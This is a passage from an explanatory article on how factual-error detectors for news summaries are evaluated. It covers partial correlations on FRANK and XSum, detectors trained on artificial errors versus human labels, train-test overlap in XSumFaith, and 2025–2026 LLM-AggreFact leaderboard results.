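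This is not far below the 82.1% scored by QuestEval, the best detector on FRANK in SummaC. When Tang and colleagues tested QuestEval on only FRANK's CNN/DailyMail summaries and separated the summarisers by age, it scored between 55.6% and 66.9%. SummaC-Conv fell from 81.6% to between 60.1% and 72.8%. Much of the two detectors' apparent success on FRANK may therefore have come from telling corpora and summarisers apart.

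Pagnoni and colleagues had noticed the same problem when they measured how closely detector scores correlated with human judgements. For FEQA, a line fitted to all the data rose clearly, but the lines for individual systems were almost flat. FEQA scores were higher for the more faithful systems, but they barely distinguished faithful from unfaithful summaries by the same system.

They recommend a partial correlation, which removes differences between groups before comparing the scores. Let M be a detector's score for a summary, H the human score, and C the combination of corpus and summariser that produced it. Because C is a set of categories, the best prediction from C is simply the group's average:

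ΔM = M − average M in group C

ΔH = H − average H in group C

partial correlation = Σ ΔM ΔH / √(Σ ΔM² × Σ ΔH²)

The paper's appendix has M instead of H in the second formula, evidently a misprint.

A detector now gets credit only for ranking a summary correctly against others from the same system and corpus. The program that looks only at the corpus would have a ΔM of zero for every summary, so it would get no credit.

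The results on XSum were poor. A partial correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no linear relationship.

| Method | What it compares | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision) | Word representations in summary and article | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-2 | Two-word sequences in summary and reference | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| FactCC | Whether the article supports each sentence | 0.07 | 0.36 |
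| DAE | Whether the article supports each grammatical link | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| FEQA | Answers from summary and article | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| QAGS | Answers from summary and article | −0.02 | 0.13 |

The four methods designed to detect factual errors did worse on XSum than ROUGE, which does not use the article. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that the methods miss the out-of-article errors so common in XSum. Also, 92% of the summaries contain factual errors, which leaves little variation for any detector to predict.

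Rank correlations look better for FactCC (0.25) and DAE (0.28), but they may be misleading. If a one-sentence summary's human score is either 0 or 1, all the wrong summaries from one system have the same ΔH. How they rank against another system's wrong summaries then depends on the two systems' averages, which partly restores the differences the method is supposed to remove.

### Training on one corpus and testing on another

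Early detectors were trained on artificial errors because human labels were scarce. Goyal and Durrett tested whether this training works on real summaries. They made two kinds of training data from reference summaries. For the first, a program swapped names, numbers or pronouns, added negations or inserted noise. For the second, a paraphrasing model rewrote each summary, and they used its tenth-best version, which is more likely to contain an error than the best. Each training set had 40,000 to 50,000 examples.

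They trained three detectors on each set. One classifies the whole sentence, DAE learns from labels for individual grammatical links, and a weaker version of DAE learns from one label per sentence. They tested all three on 500 summaries from XSumFaith. For comparison, they also trained the same detectors on the other 2,000 summaries, using their human labels.

| Training data | Sentence-level detector | DAE | DAE with sentence labels |
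|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped names and similar changes | 50.9 | 51.2 | 53.6 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 54.2 | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| Human labels from XSumFaith | 65.6 | 78.7 | 70.9 |

The detectors trained on artificial errors performed close to chance, although they did very well on new artificial errors of the same kind. One reason is that real XSum errors are often plausible additions rather than swapped words. The artificial data also treats XSum's reference summaries as correct, so a detector trained on it learns to accept the kind of unsupported additions that XSumFaith's annotators marked.

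Artificial errors worked much better on CNN/DailyMail, where references follow the article closely. DAE reached 76.7% there after training on swapped names and similar changes, while the best detector trained on XSumFaith's human labels reached only 55.9%. Artificial errors made from CNN/DailyMail were therefore more useful than human labels from XSum.

The 78.7% on XSumFaith may overstate how well DAE would do on unfamiliar articles. The training and test summaries come from the same 500 articles, each of which has five summaries. Goyal and Durrett do not explain how they chose the 500 test summaries. If they drew them at random, the chance that none of the other four summaries of a test summary's article was in the training data is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Different systems often make similar mistakes about the same article, so DAE could recognise an error it had already seen. The training and test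 data also share the same systems and annotators.

A detector trained on XSumFaith has the same advantage in any benchmark that includes those summaries, including FRANK, whose XSum summaries are the same texts. Tang and colleagues removed DAE's results on XSumFaith for this reason. DAE's score of 70.2% on summaries from recent systems is a fairer measure because those summaries come from other datasets, but DAE, unlike its competitors, had still learned from human labels on XSum. In SummaC, Laban and colleagues used an earlier version of DAE, which scored only 50.8% on XSumFaith.

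### Detector scores in 2025 and 2026

XSum summaries are still part of the standard tests. *HalluGuard* (2025) compares detectors on LLM-AggreFact, including its XSum part. The benchmark now has 11 datasets and 29,320 test items. Only 558 items (1.9%) are XSum summaries, but they account for one eleventh of the overall score because it is a simple average over the datasets.

Hobbs and Hinson list the leaderboard's six best published systems by average score as of 15 November 2026. All six are "decision models", which answer a question with probabilities instead of writing text. The table also includes Hobbs and Hinson's own system and GPT-4's 2024 result from *MiniCheck*.

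| System | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| nimble-v4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| Decider v1.2 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| Clef | 75.7 | 79.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| GauntletScore | 75.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 76.5 | 75.3 (ten datasets) |

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives almost the same average for Jev, 78.6%, with a 95% interval from 77.6% to 79.6%.

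Progress on XSum has been slow. The highest XSum score in the table is only about two points above GPT-4's in 2024. With 558 summaries, sampling error alone is about 3.5 points either way, so neither this gain nor the order of the leading systems is reliable. On the ten datasets that GPT-4 was also tested on, nimble-v4-max averages about 78%, three points higher than GPT-4.

Systems with similar scores can make different mistakes. GauntletScore combines the judgements of three language models. Hobbs and Hinson call these models readers, and also report how two of them performed alone on XSum.

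| System | Supported summaries accepted | Unsupported summaries rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 64.9% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Reader A alone | 76.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Reader B alone | 84.9% | 62.3% | 73.6% |

A publisher worried about errors might prefer GauntletScore, and one worried about discarding good summaries might prefer Reader B. The third reader, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 76.5% on a sample of 272 XSum summaries, while GauntletScore scored 74.3%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test and released its predictions so others can check the scores.

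Some of the remaining mistakes may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. The test labels are also public, so models may have seen them in training, which would make their scores too high.

Prompting also affects how well a general-purpose model performs. Seo and colleagues tested 12 language models on their corrected data, with and without nine worked examples in the prompt. The examples improved every model but one, and OpenAI's o1 with examples did best overall. Many comparisons with specialised detectors leave out worked examples, though they are simple to add.

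Language models used as judges can agree with people more often on new summaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to check news summaries written by AI browsers. GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on 94% of 880 sentences. Two people who independently labelled 269 of the sentences agreed on 87%. The 94% is plain agreement, so it is not comparable with the balanced accuracies above. But it was measured on the kind of summary the researchers wanted to check, whereas LLM-AggreFact's XSum scores are still based on errors made by BART and PEGASUS.
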